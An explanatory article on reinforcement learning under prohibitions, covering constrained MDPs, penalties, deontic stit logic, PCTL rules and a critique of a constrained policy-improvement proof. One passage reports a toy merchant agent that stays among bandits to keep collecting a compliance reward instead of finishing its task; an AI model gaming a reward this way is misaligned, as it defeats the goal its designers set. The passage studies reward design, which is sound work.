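# Local and Global Optima When an Agent Maximises Utility Under Prohibitions

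## What does it mean to maximise utility when some behaviour is forbidden?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn to act by collecting numerical rewards. A designer encodes the agent's task in the rewards, and the agent looks for the way of behaving that earns the most. Often the designer also wants to rule out certain behaviour, however much reward it would earn. The agent then has a constrained problem, which is to find the permitted way of behaving that earns the most reward. Some versions of this problem can be solved exactly, but many practical algorithms start from a permitted way of behaving and improve it step by step. Such an algorithm may stop where no small permitted change helps, even though a much better permitted way of behaving exists.

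Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home-care robot that has to remind an elderly person to take her medication, help her in and out of the shower and prepare a simple breakfast. The robot earns more reward the sooner it finishes, but the quickest order may conflict with the customs of the house. On most days breakfast follows the shower, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over her coffee. Makarova and Abbas leave the tasks in the reward and state the customs separately, as norms in a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission).

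### States, policies and value

The usual model for such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set $A(s)$ of actions available in each state $s$, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s)$ for being in state $s$. For the robot, a state might record where it stands, where the person is and which tasks remain. An action can have more than one possible outcome. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) models a mobile robot in a small grid world, where one move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

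A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. It is deterministic if it specifies one action and randomised if it gives probabilities over several. It is history-dependent if the action can also depend on how the agent reached the current state. The robot may need a history-dependent policy to follow some house rules. For example, if its state does not record whether the person has eaten, no policy based on the state alone can ensure that medication comes after breakfast. The policy must then use the history, or the designer must add "breakfast eaten" to the state.

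The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. If no state is given, "value" refers to the value from the start state.

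Without prohibitions, an agent in an MDP gains nothing from memory or randomisation. Some deterministic policy that looks only at the present state is best from every starting point at once (see the 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*). Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies, on the grounds that an optimal policy can in many cases be deterministic. Under a prohibition this becomes a real restriction, as a two-state example below shows.

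### Four forms of prohibition

A prohibition divides the policies into permitted and forbidden ones, and the constrained problem is to find

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{permitted}}} V_\pi(s_0).$$

The problem then depends on how the designer defines $\Pi_{\text{permitted}}$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, and others exist, such as a cap on the variance of the reward. Four forms cover most of the cases relevant to local and global optima.

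| Form | House rule for the robot | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action in a state | Do not open the bathroom door while someone is inside | $\pi$ never chooses action $a$ in state $s$ |
| Event that must never happen | Never give medication before breakfast on an ordinary day | $P_\pi(\text{event}) = 0$ |
| Event with bounded probability | Bump into the person on at most one day in a thousand | $P_\pi(\text{event}) \le \delta$ |
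| Budget on expected total cost | Interrupt her rest three times a day at most, on average | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le d$ |

Forbidding an action is an example of what *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an instantaneous constraint, a condition on actions, states or costs that must hold at every time step. The other forms concern whole runs of the system. A bound on the probability of a bad event can also express a requirement to achieve something. For example, "Reach the kitchen with probability at least $\lambda$", a rule with threshold $\lambda$, forbids every policy that has a probability greater than $1-\lambda$ of not getting there. An MDP with a cost signal and a budget, shown in the last row of the table, is called a constrained MDP.

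Limiting the probability of any unsafe step is different from setting a budget for the expected number of unsafe steps, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose one robot bumps into a person exactly once on half of all days, while another bumps into the person fifty times on one day in a hundred. Both average half a bump per day, so a budget on expected bumps treats them alike, although the probability of a day with any bump is 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second. As Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected (undiscounted) number of unsafe steps. A tight enough budget therefore also enforces a probability bound, but it excludes some policies that the bound would allow. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction for robots that must stay within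 a safe set for a whole episode, and state that the two formulations are not equivalent.

The form of constraint a designer needs depends on the harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates cumulative costs with an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. If the designer limits only expected energy use, the car can satisfy the limit by arriving with charge to spare on most trips, even if it runs flat on the rest. A limit on the probability of running flat would presumably suit passengers better.

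### Why a penalty is a different thing

A designer can replace the prohibition with a penalty, subtracted from the reward whenever the agent does the unwanted thing. This gives an ordinary MDP, for which good algorithms exist, but there may be no penalty that produces the level of violation the designer wants. The penalty sets how much reward makes up for a violation and doesn't directly limit the amount of violation, as a prohibition does.

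*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates the difficulty with a two-state example. An agent begins on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the right it can only stay, which earns a reward of 1 and adds 1 to a second signal. On the left it can stay, which leaves both unchanged, or move right, which earns 1 but subtracts 1 from the second signal. The second signal must not be negative on average. Suppose the agent begins on the left with probability $\tfrac34$ and moves right from there with probability $m$. Its expected reward is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 m$ and the average of the second signal is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac34 m$, so $m$ can be at most $\tfrac13$. The best permitted policy therefore moves right from the left state one time in three, for an expected reward of $\tfrac12$.

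We can replace the rule by adding $c$ times the second signal to the reward, which makes the total $\tfrac14(1+c) + \tfrac34 m(1-c)$. If $c$ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the rule. If $c$ is above 1, it never moves and earns only $\tfrac14$. At exactly $c=1$, all values of $m$ tie, so an algorithm that solves the penalised problem could return 0 or 1 just as well as $\tfrac13$.

Sometimes no penalty coefficient makes the constrained solution optimal, even as one of several tied solutions. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = \tfrac12$ the solution is $x = \pi/6$. The penalised objective $\cos x + c\sin x$ is concave, so for every $c$ its minimum lies at an end of the interval, either at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, or at 0, where the constraint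 is slack and $\cos x$ is largest. Training runs show a similar jump between extremes. In a simulated-robot task called Ant-Circle, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that a penalty coefficient of 1 produced policies that incurred massive constraint costs in pursuit of reward, while a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints improve accountability, because relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the problem, while lowering a penalty coefficient looks like tuning a parameter. They accept that a penalty may be better for expressing a soft preference. A penalty can also replace a prohibition when an event must never happen, provided the model is finite and allows the event to be avoided. A large enough penalty then makes every deterministic policy that risks the event worse than every one that does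 not. The size required depends on the smallest risk that any such policy runs, which the designer may not know.

Developers of today's AI systems use prohibitions too. Anthropic mostly explains to its Claude models why it wants them to behave in certain ways, but it also sets a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, on especially high-stakes behaviour.

### Policy improvement without a prohibition

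Standard policy iteration works perfectly when nothing is forbidden, but its constrained version gets stuck. *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) traces the standard algorithm, which repeats two steps, to Howard in 1960 and Bellman in 1966.

1. Evaluate the current policy $\pi$. Its values satisfy one linear equation per state, so a computer can solve for all of them together.
2. In each state, compute what the agent would get by taking some action $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards:

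$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_\pi(s').$$

If some action has $Q_\pi(s,a) > V_\pi(s)$, the agent switches to it, in one such state or in several at once. The agent stops changing its policy when no state has such an action.

The policy improvement theorem guarantees that such a switch never makes the agent worse off. Let $\pi'$ be the new policy. By the choice of actions, following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ thereafter is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout, from every state. Following $\pi'$ for two steps before returning to $\pi$ is at least as good as following it for one, since the agent only replaces what comes after the first step with something no worse. The same argument extends to any number of steps, and discounting shrinks the contribution of later steps towards zero. So following $\pi'$ forever is at least as good as following $\pi$ from every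 state, and strictly better wherever the switch was an improvement.

Every round strictly improves the policy, so no policy can repeat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions allow at most $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, so the process must end. But according to *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026), no polynomial in the size of the model bounds the running time, even when transitions are deterministic.

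At the end no action in any state beats the current one, which means that

$$V_\pi(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \Big[ R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_\pi(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation, and a policy that satisfies it is globally optimal. The earlier argument, run backwards, shows why. Following any other policy for one step and then switching to $\pi$ is no better than following $\pi$ throughout, because $\pi$ already takes the best first step. Following the other policy for two steps before switching is then no better than following it for one, and so on without end, so the other policy is no better than $\pi$ from any state. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) notes a practical benefit, which is that one can verify that a policy is optimal from its own action values, without comparing it with other policies. *CertRL*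 (2020) formalises the improvement theorem and the convergence of policy iteration in Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step.

Both directions of the proof assume that the set of actions $A(s)$ stays the same whatever the policy does in other states. This holds when particular actions are forbidden in particular states, because the designer can remove those actions from $A(s)$ and the same proof applies to the smaller set. A budget or a bound on the probability of an event violates the assumption, because the actions permitted in one state then depend on the choices made in another. For example, whether the robot may take a risky shortcut through the hall depends on how much risk it already runs in the kitchen.

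### Local optima and two kinds of loss

The global optimum of the constrained problem, or the best permitted policy, is the permitted policy with the highest value in a stated class, either deterministic or randomised. A deterministic permitted policy is a single-switch local optimum if no permitted change to its action in a single state would raise its value. This is essentially Makarova and Abbas's definition. Every best permitted deterministic policy is a single-switch local optimum, but a single-switch local optimum may be far from the best.

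Whether the robot can improve its policy one change at a time depends on which state's value each change must raise. Suppose the robot spends its mornings in the living room, and its policy for the kitchen is to stand idle. Sending it to the kitchen lowers the value from the start state, since it would idle there. Changing its kitchen behaviour to making breakfast leaves that value the same, since it never enters the kitchen. If only the value from the start state counts, the robot is stuck because neither change alone raises it, even with no prohibition in force. Ordinary policy improvement avoids this problem by accepting a change that raises the value of the state where the change is made, whether or not the robot currently goes there. It first improves the behaviour in the kitchen, and in a later round, going to the kitchen raises the value from the living room.

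A policy found by constrained search can fall short of the best unconstrained policy in two ways. The loss from the prohibition is the value of the best unconstrained policy minus that of the best permitted policy. The search gap is the value of the best permitted policy minus that of the policy the algorithm found. In the two-state example, an unconstrained agent earns 1 and the best permitted policy earns $\tfrac12$, so the loss from the prohibition is $\tfrac12$. If the agent may not randomise, its best permitted policy is never to move, and the loss rises to $\tfrac34$. Neither figure includes a search gap, because neither involves a search.

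Makarova and Abbas report a case with both kinds of loss. On a six-state grid, they required the robot to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.3. They listed every deterministic policy and found that the best permitted one has a value of 78.71. Their algorithm, run without random exploration, stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, a search gap of 52.68. Under a different rule on the same grid, the best permitted policy has a value of 168.42, so an agent under no rule could achieve at least that much. The 0.3 requirement therefore lowers the best achievable value by at least 89.71.

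Only the designer can reduce the loss caused by the rule, by relaxing the rule or allowing a wider class of policies. The search gap is a defect of the method, and a better algorithm could close it without changing the rule. The figure 26.03 alone doesn't show how much of the loss is of each kind, because separating them requires knowing the best permitted value. Listing every policy gives that value on a grid of six states, but twenty states with five actions each already allow about 95 trillion deterministic policies.

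## How does deontic logic state a prohibition for a learning agent?

A designer can't list the permitted policies one by one, so they need a language that can specify them with a short formula. Makarova and Abbas use stit logic, a deontic logic whose name is short for "sees to it that". In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), John Horty added a theory of obligation to it, in which what an agent ought to do depends on how good the outcomes of its actions are.

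### Actions as sets of futures

A stit model is a tree that branches towards the future. Its nodes are moments, at which the agent may have a choice. A history is one complete path through the tree, and each history has a value. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has acted. A robot that walks to the kitchen rules out the histories in which it goes elsewhere, but it doesn't choose a single history. If two histories follow the same path until some later moment, no action now can separate them.

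An agent sees to it that $A$ if $A$ holds in every history of the action it takes. The agent ought to see to it that $A$ if $A$ holds in every history of every optimal action. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) restates Horty's test of optimality. One action is at least as good as another if, whatever other agents do, its worst history is worth at least as much as the other's best. An action is optimal if no alternative is strictly better in this sense.

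The shape and action values of the tree below come from an example in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024). The story and the values of the individual histories were added for illustration.

| First action | Next action | Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | Serve a cold breakfast | Ready at once | 1 | 7 |
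| Go to the kitchen | Cook | Turns out well | 0.7 | 8 |
| Go to the kitchen | Cook | Burns | 0.3 | 4 |
| Go to the bathroom | None | She is ready to shower | 0.5 | 10 |
| Go to the bathroom | None | She is still asleep | 0.5 | 5 |

By Horty's test, neither first action is better than the other, because the bathroom may yield 5 when the kitchen could have yielded 8, and the kitchen may yield 4 when the bathroom could have yielded 10. Both are therefore optimal, and the robot has no obligation to begin with the shower.

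### Expected value in place of best and worst cases

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas work in a variant called Expected Act Utilitarianism, which ranks actions by expected value. The quality of an action $K$ at moment $m$ is

$$Q(K) = \sum_{m'} \Pr(m' \mid m)\, \max_{K'} Q(K'),$$

where $m'$ ranges over the moments to which $K$ can lead and $K'$ over the actions available there. Cooking has quality $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.8$ and a cold breakfast has 7, so going to the kitchen has quality 7. Going to the bathroom has 7.5. It is now the only optimal action, and the robot ought to see to it that the shower comes first.

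Suppose the cold breakfast were worth 10, so that going to the kitchen was the best first action. The robot would still have no obligation at the first moment to see to it that breakfast is cold, because the action "go to the kitchen" also contains the histories in which it cooks. Yet a robot that keeps acting optimally never cooks. In the 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore define a strategic obligation, which covers whatever holds in all histories that can occur under every optimal policy. This suits reinforcement learning, where an agent normally follows one policy throughout.

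The logic can be applied to an MDP by unrolling the MDP into a tree. The start state becomes the root, and each later visit to a state becomes a new moment, even if the state has occurred before. The tree keeps the MDP's transition probabilities, and the value of a history is its discounted sum of rewards. The optimal actions in the tree are therefore the same as those in the MDP.

The program of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tests whether an agent has an obligation without building the tree. It computes an optimal policy, deletes all other actions and checks whether the remaining system has the required property. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions, each reported check took between 20 and 25 seconds. The program keeps only one policy when several tie for the optimum, although the definition of an obligation refers to all of them. It may therefore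 confirm an obligation even though another optimal policy violates the required property.

### How to read a PCTL formula

The property itself is a formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which has two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false in a state. They include simple facts such as "in the kitchen", their combinations with "and" and "not", and $P_J(\varphi)$, which means that a run starting in this state satisfies $\varphi$ with a probability in the interval $J$. Path formulas describe a single run:

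- $X\,\Phi$: $\Phi$ holds in the next state.
- $\Phi\ U\ \Psi$: $\Psi$ holds at some point, and $\Phi$ holds in every state before it.
- $\Phi\ U^{\le n}\ \Psi$: the same, with $\Psi$ reached within $n$ steps.

Two abbreviations are common. $F\,\Psi$ ("eventually $\Psi$") stands for $\text{true}\ U\ \Psi$, and $G\,\Phi$ ("always $\Phi$") for $\neg F \neg \Phi$.

The rules that Makarova and Abbas impose have the form

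$$P_{\ge \lambda}(\Phi\ U\ \Psi),$$

or "with probability at least $\lambda$, stay in $\Phi$ until $\Psi$". A run that stays in $\Phi$ forever and never reaches $\Psi$ counts as a failure. A rule of pure avoidance, such as $P_{\ge 0.75}(G\,\neg\text{playground})$, has no such requirement, and an agent can satisfy it by standing still in a safe place.

Suppose the robot passes two doorways beside the bathroom on its way to the kitchen. At each it can move carefully, which always works, or quickly, which gets it through with probability 0.94 and otherwise lands it in the bathroom. The designer writes $P_{\ge 0.9}(\neg\text{bathroom}\ U\ \text{kitchen})$. Moving carefully at both doorways satisfies the path formula with probability 1, and moving quickly at only one satisfies it with probability 0.94. Moving quickly at both gives $0.94^2 \approx 0.88$, below the required 0.9. The rule therefore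 allows a quick move at either doorway but forbids every policy that moves quickly at both.

These probabilities are defined only for a fixed policy. Before a policy is chosen, a program can compute the highest and lowest probability that any policy achieves, and if the highest is below $\lambda$, no policy is permitted. The probabilities are not discounted, so a violation a thousand steps away counts in full, while a reward at that distance counts for almost nothing. For this reason Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat their problem as distinct from a constrained MDP with discounted costs. Makarova and Abbas point out that engineers often derive thresholds like $\lambda$ from the failure rates of components and from what is acceptable in the intended use.

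### The explicit reward and the implicit one

In Expected Act Utilitarianism, an agent's obligations follow from its optimal policy. But a designer who imposes a prohibition usually wants something the optimal policy doesn't deliver. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example is a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Its reward favours the quickest route, which passes a playground. The optimal policy under the mission reward alone doesn't avoid the playground, so the drone has no obligation to avoid it.

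Makarova and Abbas deal with this by distinguishing two rewards. The explicit reward $R$ encodes the mission. The obligation belongs to a second, implicit reward $R_d$ ("d" for deontic), and to satisfy the obligation is by definition to act optimally for $R_d$. The constrained problem then has two levels:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{R}_\pi(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{R_d}_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

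Nobody writes $R_d$ down, and Makarova and Abbas admit that this leads to a circular definition. Earlier work showed that step-by-step rewards can't capture some requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that describes single runs without probabilities. Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of PCTL. If so, the deontic utility must be assigned to whole histories, and someone has to decide which histories deserve a high value. Deciding this requires a logical definition of the best histories, but the utility was supposed to define "best".

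The two doorways show that the suspicion is correct, at least in the sense that matters for the two-level problem. In an MDP, any combination of optimal actions is itself an optimal policy. If some $R_d$ made exactly the three permitted policies optimal, hurrying would be an optimal action at each doorway, since one of the three policies hurries there. Hurrying at both would then be optimal too, although the rule forbids it, so no reward on states and actions can make exactly the permitted policies optimal. The designer could instead choose an $R_d$ that punishes entering the bathroom, but then only the policy that is careful at both doorways would be optimal. The two-level problem would exclude the permitted policies that hurry once, and one of those may well earn the most mission reward.

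Values on whole histories can separate the permitted policies from the forbidden one if a history also records which actions the robot took. If every history in which the robot hurries twice has value 0 and all others have value 1, the permitted policies score 1 and the forbidden one scores 0.06. But the designer must already know which policies the formula permits to choose these values, and some mornings on which the robot reached the kitchen without incident score 0. The method also fails if the robot may randomise over whole policies. A robot that hurries at both doorways on half of all mornings, and at neither on the rest, satisfies the rule with probability 0.94. The mixture's score is the average of the two policies' scores, so it can be optimal only if hurrying at both doorways is also optimal.

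This circularity is not a problem for an algorithm, which needs only the formula and a way to check it. But it weakens the idea, basic to Horty's theory, that obligations derive from utilities. In the constrained problem, the formula is given first, and a deontic utility at best restates it. Makarova and Abbas note that van Berkel and Lyon have built a stit logic of obligation without utilities. Such a logic seems a more natural fit for imposed rules.

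### Changing a policy to meet an obligation

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also proposed a method for repairing a policy that breaks a rule. The method starts from the policy with the highest reward and adjusts its action probabilities, so the result is a randomised policy. Two gradients guide the adjustment. One gives the direction in which small changes raise the probability of compliance fastest, and the other does the same for expected reward. The designers do not change the reward function, so they can measure at every step how much mission reward the agent loses by following the rule.

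Three versions were tested on the drone, whose moves succeed 70% of the time. The rule required the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, and the highest probability any policy could achieve was 0.998.

- **Line search** tries 100 steps on the straight line between the safest policy and the policy with the highest reward. Expected reward fell at first and began to rise again around step 40, but from about step 50 the policies broke the rule. The best permitted point on the line was the safest policy itself, so the search gained nothing.
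- **Average gradient** follows the mean of the two directions. Compliance rose almost to 1, far more than the rule required, while expected reward dropped from 142 to just under 110. In general this version has no guarantee of reaching the threshold.
- **Alternating gradient** follows the compliance gradient while the policy is below the threshold and the reward gradient while it is above. Compliance came to oscillate around 0.75, and expected reward reached almost 120.

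Alternating did best, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas don't prove that it finds the best permitted policy or report that policy's value. The shortfall of about 22 from the unconstrained optimum may therefore come from the prohibition, from the search missing the best permitted policy, or from both.

The method was less reliable when the agent had to discover the rewards as it went. In 24 random grid worlds, average compliance rose and then levelled off below the threshold. During this training, a separate program called a shield blocked rule-breaking actions. But shielding alone didn't teach the agent to comply. When the agent followed only the reward gradient, the policy it learned would have complied with probability below 0.2 without the shield. The 2025 algorithm of Makarova and Abbas changes one action at a time instead of following gradients.

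### Other ways to give a learning agent norms

Rules with exceptions are awkward to express as a probability bound. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic code that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits a right turn if it is safe. An automated car also needs a definition of "proceeding" that includes turning right, and a definition of "safe". Neufeld uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless another rule overrides it. A module called the normative supervisor translates the current state and the norms into this logic, and a theorem prover derives which actions are forbidden.

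In its original form, the supervisor removes the forbidden actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. If every action is forbidden, it recommends those that violate the norms least. This guarantees compliance at each step where a compliant action exists, provided the norms and the description of the state are right. It guarantees little about reward, because the agent made its plans without taking the norms into account. The agent may start on a route that the supervisor later blocks, or reach a state where every action is a violation.

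Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in the 2022 paper, moves the supervisor into training. Each forbidden action now incurs a punishment, which the agent records as a separate objective. One of the two learning methods ranks this objective above the mission. If learning reaches a true optimum and some policy avoids all violations, the agent learns a policy that earns the highest mission reward possible without violations. The size of the punishment then doesn't matter, as Neufeld claims, because doubling it doubles every policy's total punishment and leaves the policies' order unchanged. The other method uses a weighted sum of the two objectives, so the weight on compliance must be large enough. Both methods learned the same policy in a simplified Pac-Man game whose norms prohibited eating ghosts.

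This is the two-level structure with the deontic reward written out. It works because the norms forbid particular actions in particular states. No such reward could express "hurry at one doorway at most", for the reason given in the doorway argument.

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced restraining bolts, which can express rules about whole runs. An outside authority writes its requirements in a version of LTL for finite runs. The agent earns an extra reward for meeting them, and it learns to conform only "as much as possible". A small automaton tracks progress on each requirement, and its state becomes part of the agent's state, so that ordinary learning applies.

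Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show how a reward for compliance can keep an agent from finishing its task. Their agent is a merchant who gathers goods, crosses an area full of bandits and sells at a market, under a norm against taking wood from trees. The restraining bolt gives the merchant a reward of $r$ at every step on which it isn't violating the norm, including steps where no tree is near. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying is better for the merchant than taking wood only if $r$ exceeds 103.1. But if $r$ exceeds 60.0, the merchant does better to stay among the bandits and keep collecting the reward, so no value of $r$ makes it both obey and finish the job.

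One remedy is to punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, with a separate punishment for each norm. This also handles contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once an agent has broken another norm. Under one set of norms, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, hand over its goods. The punishments were 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over the goods. When the merchant was forced through one dangerous area, it gave up its goods. It then avoided the next area, even though crossing it would have earned more reward.

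The formal guarantee for bolts covers only the sum of mission reward and bolt reward. As with any penalty, an optimal policy for that sum may still break a norm if the punishment is too small, so a designer who wants a prohibition can't rely on the guarantee alone. Neufeld and colleagues set the punishments by trial and error.

The approaches so far all assume that someone can write the norms down. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have the agent infer them from demonstrators who follow the norms. If all demonstrators take the same action in a state, the agent treats it as obligatory. If they differ, it treats each observed action as permitted. It treats every action it has never seen as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, an agent learning to fetch a basket found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 states where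 it had to act, so it needed reinforcement learning to choose only in the remaining 71. By contrast, an ordinary learner on the full shopping task could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

Scheutz and Little claim that their agent never violates a norm, during training or afterwards, as long as the outcome of each action is certain. The claim also seems to require that norms depend only on the state the agent records. In their simulation, for example, standing near the exit for too long is a violation. An agent that combines steps from different demonstrators might stand there too long even though none of them did. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can land in a state that no demonstrator visited, where it has no permitted action. Scheutz and Little leave that case to future work.

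Once the agent has a fixed set of permitted actions in each state, ordinary policy improvement finds the best policy that uses only those actions. The agent may outperform its demonstrators by combining the best parts of their routes. But it cannot take a better route that breaks no norm if nobody demonstrated that route.

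## How does policy improvement work under a deontic constraint, and what has been proved?

When a constraint bounds the probability of an event, the actions permitted in each state depend on the policy, so Makarova and Abbas recompute them as the policy changes. They prove that their algorithm ends at a permitted policy that is locally optimal, but the proof relies on a test that forbidden policies can pass. A more careful computation repairs the proof, and other methods for constrained MDPs use a different test.

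### The algorithm

The algorithm accepts rules of the form $P_{\ge \lambda}(\Phi\ U\ \Psi)$. Let $x_s$, the compliance from state $s$, be the probability that a run from $s$ satisfies $\Phi\ U\ \Psi$ under the current policy. A policy is permitted if its compliance from the start state, $x_{s_0}$, is at least $\lambda$.

1. Find a permitted policy to begin with, for example one with the highest compliance that any policy achieves from the start state.
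2. Compute the value and the compliance of the current policy from every state. Compliance is 1 where success is certain and 0 where it is impossible. In the remaining states it satisfies the linear equations $x_s = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,x_{s'}$.
3. Go to a state $s$ and compute, for each action $a$ available there,
$$Y(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}.$$
This is the probability of compliance if the agent takes $a$ once and then follows the current policy. Keep the actions with $Y(s,a) \ge \lambda$. If compliance from $s$ is impossible, keep all actions.
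4. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest $Q_\pi(s,a)$, and switch to it if this raises the value.
5. Move on to the next state, updating the value and compliance after each change. Stop when a full sweep through the states changes nothing.

$Y$ is used to evaluate actions against the rule in the same way that $Q$ is used to evaluate them for reward, by assuming that the agent takes one action and then follows the old policy. The exception in step 3 is harmless because if compliance from a state is already zero, no change of action there can reduce it.

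Makarova and Abbas trace one run on a model with four states, whose rewards are 5, 10, 7 and 3. The agent starts in $s_0$ and must reach $s_3$ with probability at least 0.4.

| State visited | Change of action | Value from $s_0$ | Compliance from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (first policy) | | 69.98 | 0.44 |
| $s_0$ | none | 69.98 | 0.44 |
| $s_1$ | $a_3$ to $a_2$ | 70.39 | 0.44 |
| $s_2$ | $a_1$ to $a_4$ | 71.05 | 1.00 |
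| $s_3$ | none | 71.05 | 1.00 |

The algorithm then has to visit every state again to check that nothing more will change, which can take a lot of computation in a large model. Comparing all the policies confirms that 71.05 is the best permitted value. This case was easy because the switch in $s_2$ raised both value and compliance. On the six-state grid described earlier, the same algorithm stopped far below the best permitted value.

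### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.2 of the 2025 paper states that the algorithm converges to a single-switch local optimum (Definition 4.1), which is a permitted policy that the agent cannot improve by making a permitted change to its action in a single state. The theorem covers only the version of the algorithm without random exploration, because an agent that sometimes picks actions at random can also make its policy worse.

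The proof has four steps. In the first, Makarova and Abbas argue that every policy the algorithm produces is permitted. The initial policy is chosen to be permitted, and the test in each state keeps only actions that "ensure continued satisfaction of the constraint".

The second step is to show that the value from the start state never falls. The algorithm switches to an action only if this raises the value of the state where it makes the switch, and by the policy improvement theorem, such a switch doesn't lower the value of any other state. The prohibition doesn't affect this argument, which only compares the old policy with the new one.

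As in ordinary policy iteration, the switches must end because no policy can recur and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

Finally, Makarova and Abbas describe the policy at which the algorithm stops. Let $C(s)$ be the set of actions that pass the test in state $s$. No action in $C(s)$ improves on the current one, so

$$V_\pi(s) = \max_{a \in C(s)} \Big[ R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_\pi(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

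This resembles the Bellman optimality equation, which guarantees a global optimum when nothing is forbidden. But here the sets $C(s)$ depend on the final policy. A permitted policy that differs from the final policy in several states may use actions outside these sets. The equation doesn't rule out such a policy being better, so the theorem guarantees only a local optimum.

### Does the test preserve permission?

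The second and third steps of the proof are sound. The first step needs closer checking because the prohibition applies from the start state, but the algorithm compares $Y(s,a)$ with $\lambda$ in the state where it changes the action.

A small example, which is not in the paper, shows that the difference matters. A robot in the hall must reach the kitchen with probability at least 0.85. From the hall it gets to the kitchen doorway with probability 0.9, and otherwise it becomes stuck for good. At the doorway it can move carefully, which always works, or quickly, which earns more but leaves it stuck with probability 0.14. The first policy moves carefully and has a compliance of 0.9 from the hall, so it is permitted. The algorithm then tests the quick move at the doorway. It finds $Y = 0.86$, which is above 0.85, and makes the switch. Compliance from the hall is now

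$$0.9 \times 0.86 = 0.774,$$

and the new policy is forbidden. No later sweep corrects this, because the quick move continues to pass the test at the doorway and earns more than the careful one.

The two doorways beside the bathroom, from the discussion of PCTL, lead to the same failure. The threshold there is 0.9, and each quick move succeeds with probability 0.94. Suppose quick moves earn more and the robot begins with a policy that is careful at both doorways. If the algorithm visits the first doorway first, the quick move there passes the test, because the probability of compliance is still 0.94. The quick move at the second doorway also passes at 0.94, because the test counts only the doorway still ahead. The robot now makes the quick move at both doorways, and its probability of compliance from the start is only 0.88. If the algorithm visits the second doorway first, the quick move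 at the first doorway fails the test, because the probability of compliance there now includes both quick moves and is 0.88.

The test can also be too strict. Suppose the robot reaches the kitchen directly with probability 0.95 and otherwise enters a side room. From there, a slow route always succeeds, and a higher-utility route succeeds half the time. With the higher-utility route, the probability of compliance from the start would be $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$, above a threshold of 0.85. The algorithm still rejects that route because 0.5 is below 0.85. It may therefore stop at a policy that a single permitted switch would improve, so the fourth step of the proof fails as well.

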